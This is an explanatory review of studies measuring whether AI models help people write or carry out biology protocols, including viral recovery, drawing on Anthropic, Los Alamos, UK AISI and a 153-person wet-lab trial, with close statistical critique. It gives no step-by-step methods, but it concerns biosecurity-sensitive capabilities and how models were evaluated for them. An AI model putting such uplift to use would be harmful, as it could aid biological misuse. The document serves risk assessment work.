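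An average of about four failures is therefore compatible with almost any chance of full success from zero to roughly three in four. The trial's results narrow this range somewhat, since none of the 12 biologists with Mythos Preview wrote a flawless protocol. Even at a true rate of 22 percent, a group of 12 would produce no flawless protocols about one time in 20, so lower rates are hard to exclude. A group this small could also miss real progress, since at the 15 percent rate in the last row of the table, it would have about a one in seven chance of producing no flawless protocols.

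The main argument for using average failures as the endpoint, despite what an average hides, is that it can reveal a difference that a count of flawless protocols would miss. None of the six biologists with the internet and none of the 12 with Mythos Preview wrote a flawless protocol, so by that measure Anthropic's trial would have shown no difference between the arms. Counting failures revealed a large one. Average failures are a good way to detect whether a model helps, though a poor way to show whether the help is enough. Publishing the number of failures in each protocol alongside the average would give readers a better idea of both.

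### What a perfect protocol would leave out

Anthropic warns that a "significant protocol-to-execution gap remains even with a perfect-scoring protocol", because the procedure is difficult even for experts. It had cautioned earlier, with Opus 4.5, that how well people write protocols may correlate poorly with how well they carry them out.

Critical failures in a written protocol can also sometimes be corrected. The graders mark a finished document, whereas someone in a laboratory could show it to a specialist, look up a doubtful step or ask the model what went wrong. Two fatal errors that a specialist would spot in minutes may be less of an obstacle than one that nobody recognises. How much this helps depends on the user. According to Anthropic, testers of Claude Mythos 5.1 found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while those who did not carried the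 errors forward. Testers of Claude Mythos 5 reported that its protocols stayed superficial until an expert refined them, and that the model recovered poorly when they pointed out its mistakes. A protocol with a few critical failures may therefore be much more useful to a trained virologist than to a novice, even though its grade would be the same.

The trial also could not measure how much time a model saves, because every participant had the same 16 hours. Anthropic's crop-protection exercise with Mythos 5 gives some indication. Its teams took 16 hours to produce strategies and protocols that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. These are expert guesses about work that nobody did, but if they are even roughly right, saving time could be an important form of uplift for people who can already write a good protocol.

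### Automated tests after April 2026

The protocol trial does not appear among the evaluations Anthropic listed for Mythos 5 in June 2026 or for Mythos 5.1 in September. The company ran no trials with human participants for Opus 4.8 in May or Opus 5 in July because neither model advanced its frontier. Its human trials for Mythos 5 dealt with novel weapons, whereas the protocol trial deals with a known virus. Anthropic explained at the time of Opus 4.8 that it had prioritized better tests for novel weapons because it already had safeguards against known ones.

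This makes sense for decisions about safeguards, which another protocol trial would probably not have changed. But it leaves gaps in the public record of how well people write protocols with AI, at a time when models were improving quickly. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, urges Anthropic to expand its evaluations with human participants.

For known biological threats, Anthropic relied more on automated tests, including two long virology tasks that a model completes without a human participant. In each task, which covers a different virus, the model designs genetic sequences and writes laboratory protocols. Anthropic considers an overall score above 0.80 notable. On the first task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89 in 2025. Later, Mythos Preview scored 0.81, Mythos 5 0.77 and Mythos 5.1 0.81. The scores show no upward trend even though the models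 differ greatly in ability, so the task is no longer much use for tracking progress.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5 lost points because its answers were shorter than an earlier model's and often skipped small sub-steps that earn marks under the rubric. The company did not think the model had become less capable. An expert may leave out a sub-step because any trained reader would know to do it, but a novice may need it spelled out. Whether an omission should lose marks depends on who is meant to follow the protocol, so a single rubric cannot suit both trained readers and novices.

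High scores on these tasks also do not mean that a model's protocols would work. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview scored 0.90 and 0.94 on the protocol-design parts of the two tasks, but the same model, working alone on the virology trial's task, made an average of four fatal errors. The tasks and rubrics differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the contrast is a reason to ask for both measures.

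### Non-experts and rival models

Anthropic's participants had PhDs, so its trial does not show what AI does for people without that training. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for viral recovery as non-experts with only the internet.

The figure could describe a rise from 2 percent to just under 10 percent, or a far more alarming rise from 15 percent to just under 75 percent, if it is a risk ratio. The rise from either starting point would be smaller if it is an odds ratio.

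The British result and Anthropic's both point to substantial uplift in writing protocols, and differ mainly in how often the protocols reach a usable standard. In Anthropic's trial, even PhD biologists with a strong model failed to write a complete protocol. But the two trials used different standards. Anthropic's graders looked for 18 specific fatal errors, and a protocol can be feasible in a looser sense while still needing corrections. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty.

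Testing a written protocol in a laboratory can give firmer grounds for calling it "feasible", but it matters who does the work. If trained scientists succeed with a non-expert's protocol, they show that the instructions are sound, at least for people like themselves. They may have filled in missing details or corrected small mistakes without thinking about it, and their success would not show that the protocol's writer could have carried it out. The finding about written protocols should therefore not be counted as evidence for the institute's separate claim about how novices perform in the laboratory.

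In 2026, the American company Reflection AI ran a small protocol trial that compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Graders scored the protocols using a rubric with 14 indicators, without a laboratory check. Comparing two models addresses a narrower question than comparing a model with the internet. If people do equally well with Beam and Kimi K3, releasing Beam may add little to the help already available, but both models could still give considerable uplift over a search engine. A small trial is also poorly suited to showing that two models are equivalent.

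## Small trials in real laboratories

A graded protocol cannot show whether its writer could carry it out, so some researchers began giving people laboratory work instead. The earliest published trials, with eight and ten participants, were too small to measure uplift with any precision, but they gave a first idea of which tasks people can manage without AI and what goes wrong when a beginner follows a chatbot's instructions in the lab.

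### Too easy to show uplift

In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people followed basic biology protocols in a real laboratory. Some had a version of Claude and the others had only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but noted that everyone, including those without Claude, did "surprisingly well" on every task.

A ceiling effect would explain both observations. Anthropic's account gives no success rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. If each arm had four people and three of the four with only the internet succeeded, Claude's users could do no better than four out of four. That would leave one failure among eight people, and even if Claude were useless, that failure would have an even chance of falling in the internet-only arm. Four successes against three would therefore be almost no evidence of whether Claude helped.

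The success of the internet-only arm is more informative about tacit knowledge. Anthropic inferred from it that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many people had suggested, but stressed that the pilot was very small and the protocols fairly basic. The inference also depends on how inexperienced the participants were, which Anthropic did not specify.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026) rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn, based on their own experience as scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques, such as transferring small volumes of liquid, in days with supervision or weeks without it, that learning to run a whole protocol in order takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. Basic protocols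 mostly test the skills that people learn fastest, so Anthropic's pilot gives little evidence of how novices would cope when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong. Jia and colleagues argue that the quickly learned skills matter most for security because, in their view, the simplest routes to misuse need nothing more, but a laboratory pilot cannot test this judgement about threats.

### The Los Alamos pilot

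Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and the other five to use the internet alone. They encouraged the ChatGPT group to use "deep research", a mode in which the model searches many sources before answering. OpenAI provided access to ChatGPT and some technical advice.

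In a three-day task, participants had to get harmless bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and make a protein from it. The researchers provided all the materials and equipment, and a technician had confirmed beforehand that the task could be done with them. Participants worked separately while observers watched. Each day's work depended on the previous day's, and anyone who failed could try a second time. At the end, the researchers tested the samples for the protein with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules.

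| Outcome | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Finished on the first attempt, protein confirmed | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2.0 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Finished within two attempts, protein confirmed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 |

Romero-Severson and colleagues report that 4 of 5 and 3 of 5 participants completed the task within two attempts. The results for individual participants match those totals, but they show two more internet-only participants finishing on the second attempt, while the text gives only one. The larger discrepancy is in what counts as completing the task. Participants passed each day mainly if their bacteria had grown, and bacteria can grow without making the protein. One person in each arm passed all three days but had no detectable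 protein at the end. The paper's methods define success as detecting the protein, and by that definition 3 of 5 and 2 of 5 succeeded.

The ChatGPT group is ahead in every row, but only by one or two people. All four rows are based on the same ten people, so they aren't independent evidence.

Five of the six failures on the first attempt happened on the second day. Everyone who reached the third day passed it, so that stage could not be used to distinguish between the arms. On the second attempt, two internet-only participants resumed at day two, while the others started again from day one. This probably had little effect, because everyone who repeated day one passed it.

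Help from experts is a more serious problem for the comparison. Participants who got stuck could ask for assistance, for example with writing another prompt, though the experts tried not to lead them directly to the next step. Those who reached a dead end got brief guidance before their second attempt. This made sense in a pilot meant to find out where people run into trouble, because participants who gave up early would provide no data on later stages. But it means the trial compared ChatGPT with the internet when both groups also had expert help.

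The help could have biased the result in either direction. If people with only the internet got stuck more often, they probably received more help, which would have hidden some of ChatGPT's benefit. Help with prompts was useful only to the ChatGPT group, so it could have exaggerated that benefit. Romero-Severson and colleagues don't report how much help each person received, so readers cannot correct for it. The first-attempt figures are less affected than the later ones, but the experts were available during first attempts too. The researchers concluded that the task was a poor test of uplift because people could finish it too easily without AI, but they warned that the help makes even this conclusion uncertain.

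Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) was less cautious in its own publicity, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research*, a short summary that came out five months before the paper. It said the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors" and did not mention the internet-only arm. In the paper, Romero-Severson and colleagues claim only that the results are consistent with uplift in skills. That is correct, but the results are also consistent with no uplift.

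### Problems that appeared at the bench

While designing the trial, the Los Alamos researchers had volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that could see, listen and speak. The researchers expected untrained people to find spoken and video guidance easier to follow than text, but volunteers found it distracting. Some disliked the voice or thought the model interrupted with too many questions, and some had trouble setting up the camera to show their work. They generally ended up relying on written instructions.

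This version of ChatGPT also made up equipment controls. It repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none, which confused them considerably. The researchers called this the "red-button problem", and it seemed to go away when they switched to o1 with deep research for the trial itself. But o1's answers were often so detailed that people lost time searching them for what they needed.

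Graders of a written plan would probably have missed both problems. An instruction to press a red button looks reasonable to a grader who doesn't know which machine the reader will use. Extra detail usually earns marks under a rubric, even though it can slow down someone working at the bench. A model could therefore improve its users' scores in a written-plan trial while becoming harder to use in a laboratory.

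Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that AI companies might limit misuse by having models refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment. Their observations only weakly support this idea. When a model's instructions are wrong, a refusal may even help users if they turn to the manual instead. Refusals would hinder an attacker only if the model usually got such details right, and in that case they would also hinder students.

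*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the first-attempt result "suggestive" but gives more weight to these observations than to the success rates. That seems right for a trial of this size. However, the observations are one-sided, because the paper has no similar account of how people with only the internet went wrong. They may have lost just as much time to confusing web pages.

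### The UK institute's unpublished studies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has made a stronger claim but published much less detail. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, novices in AISI's internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM", and those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The report covers these results in two sentences, which give no sample size, success rate, task or model and don't indicate whether anyone attempted the tasks without AI.

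AISI presents this as evidence that models' troubleshooting skill, which exceeds that of human experts on AISI's test questions, translates into real help. That does not follow without a comparison group. A few successes would be enough to make the statement true, and people with only the internet might have succeeded too, as they did in Anthropic's pilot. This is less likely if the tasks were hard, but AISI has not said how it judged their difficulty.

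The model's advice may explain the link between heavier use and success, or more determined participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder. Success could also have led to heavier use, because people who get further through a procedure have more to ask about.

Press coverage made the laboratory evidence look stronger than it was. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported the nearly fivefold result for written viral-recovery protocols and added that AISI had tested the capability in a laboratory. AISI says it tested selected AI-generated protocols in the laboratory to check whether its rubric's scores were realistic. It does not say that the non-experts carried out their own protocols. The fivefold figure is also an odds ratio (4.7, confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 15 percent of the internet-only group had written a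 feasible protocol, an odds ratio of 4.7 would put the group with AI at about 45 percent, only three times as high.

AISI has said it hopes to release more of its laboratory results. Until the report came out in 2025, it had shared its findings mainly within government and with AI companies, as it explained in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also reasonably withholds details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. But the number of participants and the success rate in each arm would not help an attacker, and outsiders need them to judge whether the studies found uplift.

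### Describing what happened or testing for an effect

With five people in each arm, a gap of fewer than four successes cannot reach statistical significance on Fisher's exact test, the usual test for samples this small. In the Los Alamos trial, the gap on the first attempt was two. If ChatGPT had made no difference, a gap at least that large in favour of the ChatGPT arm would still have occurred by chance about 26 percent of the time. For confirmed protein after two attempts, the corresponding probability is 50 percent.

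A trial with five people per arm would probably miss even a large effect. If the true success rates matched those on the first attempt, 20 percent without ChatGPT and 60 percent with it, a trial of that size would reach significance only about one time in seven. Reaching significance 80 percent of the time would take about 25 people per arm.

Small samples are much better at revealing common problems than rare ones. If a difficulty affects half of all users, there is only about a 3 percent chance that none of five users will have it. If it affects one user in ten, that chance is 59 percent. Five participants were therefore enough to show that o1's answers were too long, but a trial of that size could easily have missed a rare and more dangerous mistake, or a rare participant whom the model helped a great deal.

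Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should not depend on significance tests. They say people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and the outcome is too hard to measure. They also think regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They would prefer detailed records of each stage, including the number and type of mistakes, and would give observations of how people use the model as much weight as success rates. Researchers could then build automated tests around the points where AI helped or misled people, and repeat those tests on new models.

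The paper does not conclude that small studies are good enough. Its rule of thumb is that the number of people in the assisted arm should be about one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up on the AI after a failed attempt. For a dedicated attacker with a 1 percent chance of giving up, this means at least 100 people. The paper justifies this number by the need to detect successful uplift that happens about 1 percent of the time, but it does not explain why the chance of giving up should match how often the model helps. Even with 100 people, there is a 37 percent chance of never seeing an event that happens to one person in a hundred. By the same rule, an arm of five suits an attacker who is not very dedicated and has a 20 percent chance of giving up after each failure.

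The case for description is strongest when researchers are still working out what to measure, and weaker as a general rule. People differ, so one unusually handy participant can change the result of a trial with five people in each arm, which is a reason to run larger randomised trials. Companies also have to make yes-or-no decisions, as Anthropic did when it chose the safeguards for Opus 4. Description alone cannot show what a model contributed. Observers saw that long answers slowed people down, but those people may still have worked faster than they would have with a search engine.

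Choosing a main outcome in advance also keeps researchers and readers from picking the most striking number afterwards. The Los Alamos results support risk ratios from 1.3 to 3, depending on the outcome used. Romero-Severson and colleagues published all the underlying results, but a reader who sees only the first-attempt figures will get a much stronger impression of uplift than the confirmed-protein results justify.

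Researchers can test for an effect and describe what happened in the same trial. In the 153-person trial that followed, Hong and colleagues preregistered their main endpoint and also tracked how far participants got through each procedure. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) later used the participants' chat records in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* to show that the models had often given incorrect advice, which success rates alone could not have revealed.

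## The 153-person laboratory trial of 2025

In June 2025, 153 novices began eight weeks of work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong and colleagues ran the trial with Active Site, a research nonprofit, and published it in February 2026. At the time, it was the largest and longest trial of its kind. It had about 15 times as many participants as the Los Alamos pilot, and the work was much harder. Three of the five tasks resembled parts of viral recovery, the procedure that Anthropic's biologists had only written about.

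### Participants and their resources

The researchers recruited people in the Boston area through universities, social media, recruitment sites and community events. They excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The average age was about 24, and about seven in eight participants had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Laboratory experience, scored from 0 to 30, averaged 4.4 in the internet-only arm and 5.0 in the assisted arm.

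The participants were inexperienced but not typical members of the public. The 127 who took a test of non-verbal reasoning at the end averaged about 115, on a scale where 100 is the population average. Those with higher scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells, so a less able group might have done worse.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the assisted arm and 76 to the internet-only arm, using a public source of random numbers so that outsiders could check for tampering. The arms were similar in most respects, but 15 people in the assisted arm had a bachelor's or master's degree, compared with 7 in the internet-only arm. If this imbalance had any effect, it probably favoured the assisted arm.

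All participants had four hours of training in using chatbots before the researchers assigned them to an arm. They could then attend 39 four-hour sessions, held five days a week, for a total of 156 hours. The researchers paid them by the hour, with a bonus for finishing the study. Participants attended 37 sessions on average.

The assisted arm could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. These ran without safety classifiers, the automated filters that watch for dangerous content. GPT-5 became available on day 28 of 39, and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. METR (2026) counted four frontier model launches during the trial, which its researcher Luca Righetti helped lead. Participants therefore did most of their work with models that newer ones were already replacing.

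People in the internet-only arm could use search engines, videos, scientific papers and open textbooks. They could read discussion forums but not post questions. Firewalls blocked AI tools, and neither arm was allowed to study the tasks outside the sessions. In a survey at the end, 4 of the 69 internet-only participants who answered said they had used AI at least once during the study, which is too few to have hidden a large effect.

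### Five goals without instructions

The researchers set goals for participants, but staff gave no technical instruction. Participants had to find their own protocols and choose suitable materials from those in stock. They could try again as often as time allowed.

The warm-up task was to measure out very small volumes of liquid accurately. Three core tasks followed. In cell culture, participants had to keep human cells alive and growing through three rounds. In molecular cloning, they had to assemble two plasmids (small rings of DNA) without errors. In virus production, they had to get cells to make enough of a harmless virus. The last task was to measure the amount of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, in a sample.

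The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks. The researchers reasoned that anyone who failed one of them would fail to make a virus.

Participants could divide their time as they liked, with three restrictions. They had to pass an easier version of the warm-up, or spend ten days trying, before starting the core tasks. Only those who had succeeded with their cells could attempt virus production. The RNA task opened in session 23, which left at most 17 sessions for it.

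Participants submitted samples under secret codes. Two coordinators knew which arm each participant was in, but they shuffled the samples from both arms together before passing them on and took no part in assessing them. The results came from laboratory instruments and DNA sequencing, so there was much less room for judgement than in a written-plan trial.

Hong and colleagues registered the trial before participants began. They registered the full statistical plan after the start, but before they knew who was in which arm. These precautions are especially valuable because one funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, and its members might welcome a finding of no uplift. The Forum was also represented on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

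### The main result

Four people in the assisted arm (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only arm (6.6 percent). The researchers had planned to test only whether AI helped (a one-sided test), and the p-value was 0.759. If the models had made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would have occurred by chance about 76 percent of the time.

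The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. With two more successes, the assisted arm would have had the higher success rate.

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers by the nonprofit Active Site, says that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances of completing each one. That would be true only if success at one task had no bearing on success at another. The rules required participants to pass cell culture before producing the virus. Even allowing for that, if success at cloning were unrelated to success at the other two tasks, about four people in the whole trial would have completed all three, but nine did.

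The successes were therefore concentrated in a small group, perhaps of unusually capable or careful people. This makes the main comparison even less reliable, because its result depends heavily on how many such people happened to be assigned to each arm.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Based on pilot work, the researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet-only arm and 40.4 percent of the assisted arm to finish. At those rates, about 75 people per arm would have given 90 percent statistical power. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports median forecasts of 12 and 27 percent.

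Because far fewer people finished, the trial had much less power than planned. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. Starting from 6.6 percent, those odds ratios correspond to success rates of about 12 percent (nearly double) and 17 percent. By the usual approximation, 80 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 2 would have required more than 300 people per arm.

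The confidence interval for the difference between the arms runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6.9 points in favour of AI. The result is therefore strong evidence against a gain as large as the 21.6 points the researchers designed the trial to detect, but it does not prove that the models had no effect.

The same expected gain looks much more plausible as a ratio. A rise from 18.8 to 40.4 percent is a risk ratio of 2.15, inside the interval, which ends at 2.62. Active Site writes that the result gives "some confidence" that there was not a large effect. That is right about the number of additional people who could do this work in eight weeks, but the trial does not rule out a large proportional increase. Such an increase would matter more where more people succeed without AI, for instance because they have more time.

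The trial also gave researchers a baseline for how many novices can do such work without AI, which experts had disagreed about. In this trial, 5 of 76 succeeded (6.6 percent, with a confidence interval from about 3 to 14 percent). METR argues that this baseline will make later trials easier to interpret, and gives the example of a future gain of 15 percentage points, which would more than triple the success rate. The comparison would be fair only if the later trial used similar tasks and participants, which is one reason to run a new internet-only arm each time.

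### Results on single tasks

More people succeeded at single tasks than at all three core tasks, so comparisons on single tasks provide more evidence about whether AI helped. The statistical plan listed success rates for each task as secondary outcomes.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Assisted (77 people) | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
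| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The assisted arm did better on every task except cloning, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with success rates of 68.8 percent with assistance and 55.3 percent without (P = 0.059). This P value is again from a one-sided test, and the more common two-sided test would give a value close to 0.1.

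Among participants who attended fully, about 80 percent of those with AI and about 63 percent of those without it succeeded at cell culture, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). The researchers had planned this as a supporting analysis. It included 64 people in each arm, who generally had to be present for at least 90 percent of the time in at least 35 sessions.

The result among full attenders is weaker evidence than it looks, and the result for all 153 participants deserves more weight. In both analyses, 11 more people succeeded at cell culture in the assisted arm than in the internet-only arm (51 against 40 among full attenders). The difference became statistically significant among full attenders because that analysis left out 25 people, 21 of whom had failed. Leaving people out after random assignment can also bias a comparison if AI affects who keeps coming, though there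 is no clear sign of that here, since the two arms lost almost the same number.

The number of tests is another reason for caution. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing the tasks separately, because they regarded each as a different skill. With four independent tests at the 5 percent level, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one will be significant even if AI has no effect.

The results for individual tasks also differed from what the researchers had expected. When calculating the sample size, they assumed that AI would help most with cloning, raising success from 58.5 to 85.5 percent, and hardly at all with cell culture, raising it from 53 to 58 percent. In the trial, the largest gain was in cell culture, and slightly fewer people succeeded at cloning with AI than without it. Cloning includes choosing the right pieces of DNA from their sequences, a task that might seem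 well suited to a language model.

Cell culture was also the task on which tacit knowledge seemed likely to matter most. People usually learn from a mentor how to avoid contaminating cells and how to tell from their appearance whether they are healthy. Yet more than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded without instruction. Hong and colleagues conclude that this challenges the assumption that the task is hard to learn without a teacher. They also describe the success rate as much higher than anticipated, though it was only about two percentage points above the 53 percent in their sample-size calculation. In cloning and virus production, by contrast, novices fell far short of expectations.

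### Signs of a benefit in the other analyses

Several other analyses suggest that AI helped somewhat. Some belonged to the statistical plan. Those that the researchers added later need more caution.

| Analysis | Planned before the researchers knew the arms? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to succeed at cell culture | Yes, as exploratory | 6.0 days shorter with AI (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 11.1) |
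| Success on a typical task, pooling all five | No | 1.4 times as likely with AI (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) |
| Progress through the steps of each task | Not among the planned outcomes | Assisted arm ahead at 21 of 22 steps |

The most secure of these findings is that the assisted arm succeeded at cell culture faster. Half of the assisted arm had succeeded after 31 days, and half of the internet-only arm after 45. Assisted participants also needed fewer attempts, with a median of three instead of four. But the faster times are not independent support for the higher success rate. The average time was six days shorter in the assisted arm, but the researchers counted people who never succeeded up to the end of the trial, so this difference reflects both faster success and more people succeeding. They also compared times on the other tasks and on the core tasks together. Half of the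 assisted arm passed the warm-up after about two days, compared with three for the internet-only arm, but there was no clear difference on the remaining tasks.

For the pooled estimate, Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to the results of all five tasks, allowing for differences in participants' skill, and used it to predict results on a new, similar task. This makes better use of the data than the primary endpoint because it draws on 279 successes instead of nine. The best estimate is a modest benefit, but the interval runs from a 26 percent reduction in the success rate to an increase of more than two and a half times, so it is quite plausible that there is no benefit.

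The figure of 1.4 refers to completing one whole task, not a step within it or a whole project. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, incorrectly presents it as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement". If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4 at each of three independent stages, someone who had to complete all of them would be 2.7 times as likely to succeed. The observed ratio for completing all three core tasks was 0.79, with an interval so wide that 2.7 falls only just outside it.

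The step analysis covers the four tasks after the warm-up. The researchers divided each task into stages, from starting work to final success, and recorded how far each participant got. A larger share of the assisted arm reached every step except the last one in cloning. (Active Site gives the count as 16 of 17 in its summary, where the paper has 21 of 22.)

The 22 steps are far from independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, and the same 153 people attempted all the tasks. A group that started slightly ahead could therefore easily stay ahead at nearly every step. The chance of getting at least 21 heads in 22 independent coin tosses is about five in a million, but that calculation does not apply here.

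A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps supports a more cautious conclusion. Hong and colleagues put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task, which leaves up to a 19 percent chance that it did not help. Their model also assumes that AI improves the odds of getting past each step of a task by the same factor. That assumption fits cloning poorly, because more AI-assisted than internet-only participants made at least one plasmid that was correct or nearly so (22 against 18), but fewer made both plasmids without errors (12 against 14).

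The count also depends on which steps are chosen. For virus production, 10 people in each arm reached the intermediate goal the researchers had set, but the assisted arm was ahead by the easier standard that the step analysis used at that stage. Some steps also measured less than their names suggest. Rodriguez and colleagues later found that 56 assisted participants were recorded as requesting the correct materials for cloning, but only 29 of them used a workable combination and method in their final attempt.

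The step analysis can show an early difference between the arms that the success rates miss. In the assisted arm, 14 people completed the calibration needed to measure RNA, compared with 7 in the other arm, but the gap shrank to 8 against 5 for the final measurement. AI may have helped novices through the early stages without getting many more of them to the end. With more than eight weeks, some of those people might have finished, or they might have stayed stuck.

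### Conditions that affected the results

The laboratory was already equipped and stocked, so participants had to choose the right materials but did not have to buy anything, set up equipment or explain to a supplier why they wanted the materials.

Participants also did not carry the product of one task into the next, because the researchers had chosen incompatible materials for safety. They also made cloning simpler than it often is in practice. Completing all three core tasks shows only that a person has three of the necessary skills, and Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that successful participants could run a laboratory or complete a whole project alone.

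Other conditions made the work harder than it might be for a motivated person working independently, who would face none of them. Participants had only 156 hours, could not ask a knowledgeable person for help, and had to stop thinking about the tasks when they left for the day. It is therefore hard to say whether the success rates overstate or understate what novices could do outside the trial, and even harder to say how the conditions affected the difference between the arms.

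Results for single tasks are also hard to interpret because some tasks depended on others. In virus production, 14 assisted participants and 9 internet-only participants succeeded, a ratio of 1.54. But more of the assisted arm had passed cell culture, which was required to attempt the task. Among participants who had passed it, 26 percent of the assisted arm and 21 percent of the internet-only arm produced enough virus, a ratio of about 1.2. Some of the apparent help with virus production may therefore have been help with growing cells.

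The researchers relaxed several thresholds during and after the trial. On the second day, after few participants had passed the warm-up, they doubled the error allowed for moving on. Before anyone had submitted a sample, they reduced the amount of DNA required for an intermediate cloning goal. After the trial, they lowered the standard for virus production to a fifth of the original, explaining that participants had received only small amounts of material. They set the new standard to match what their own staff could achieve.

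The last of these changes affects the primary endpoint. The researchers still did not know who was in which arm, so they could not have picked a threshold to favour either one. However, the success rates of 5.2 and 6.6 percent apply to the easier standard and might have been lower under the original one. Before unblinding, the researchers also replaced their preregistered significance test, which is unreliable with so few successes.

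### How participants used the models

Participants in the assisted arm varied widely in how much they used the models. The amount of text the models generated for each person ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Two people withdrew within 48 hours without using a model. Hong and colleagues kept them in the main analysis, which is standard practice because it preserves the random assignment.

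About 40 percent of the assisted arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph of cells or a failed result could have helped them find out what went wrong. The true share may be lower, because the researchers could count uploads to OpenAI's and Google's models but not to Claude. METR cites the figure as a sign that participants may have been slow to learn how to get the most from AI, and adds that outside developers might need months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

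The evidence that inexperience with AI held participants back is mixed. People who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that more use does not simply lead to more success, but the estimates are too imprecise to settle the question. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a strong positive relationship is still possible. People who were struggling may also have asked more questions, which would make the models look less useful than they were. The link the UK AI Security Institute found between heavier use and success has the same weakness.

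In the exit survey, both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone demonstrate a technique may convey tacit knowledge better than reading about it, which is plausible for skills such as handling cells without contaminating them. The comparison may slightly understate how helpful AI was, though, because participants divided their use between models from three companies. OpenAI's models generated about 42 percent of the text, Google's 33 percent and Anthropic's 26 percent. A rating for AI as a whole might have been higher than the rating for any one model.

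Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the assisted arm became less confident that AI was helpful, while those in the internet-only arm became more confident that it would have helped them. Both arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the assisted arm's disappointment to the models' limitations rather than the difficulty of the work. The assisted participants may instead have begun with unrealistic hopes. The internet-only participants could not test theirs, and may have imagined that a chatbot would have solved problems that the assisted arm was also struggling with.

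## What participants' records show about where they failed

Survey answers cannot show whether the models gave the assisted participants poor help or the participants expected too much. Chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks are better evidence because transcripts record what participants asked and how the model answered, and notebooks record what participants then did at the bench. With both, researchers can distinguish participants who followed bad advice from those who made mistakes carrying out good advice, a difference that success rates alone don't show.

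Why participants failed affects how long the trial's result will remain useful. According to METR, the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. Those lower estimates could hold for years if most participants failed because they lacked practical skill, since better models might change little. If most failed because the models gave them wrong answers, the estimates would hold only until the models improve.

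### Reading the records

An assisted participant could fail because the model answered a clear question wrongly, or because the question was too vague for the model to answer well. The participant could also ignore or misread a correct answer, or understand it and then make a mistake in the hands-on work. Researchers can tell from a notebook that someone used the wrong materials, but they need the transcript to tell whether a model had recommended them.

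Reading the transcripts is slow because assisted participants wrote an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 65,000 over the whole trial. METR lists finding the wrong advice among hundreds of pages as a practical problem that future trials will have to solve. Whoever reads the transcripts also has to know the right answer, so it makes sense to start with a decision that has one.

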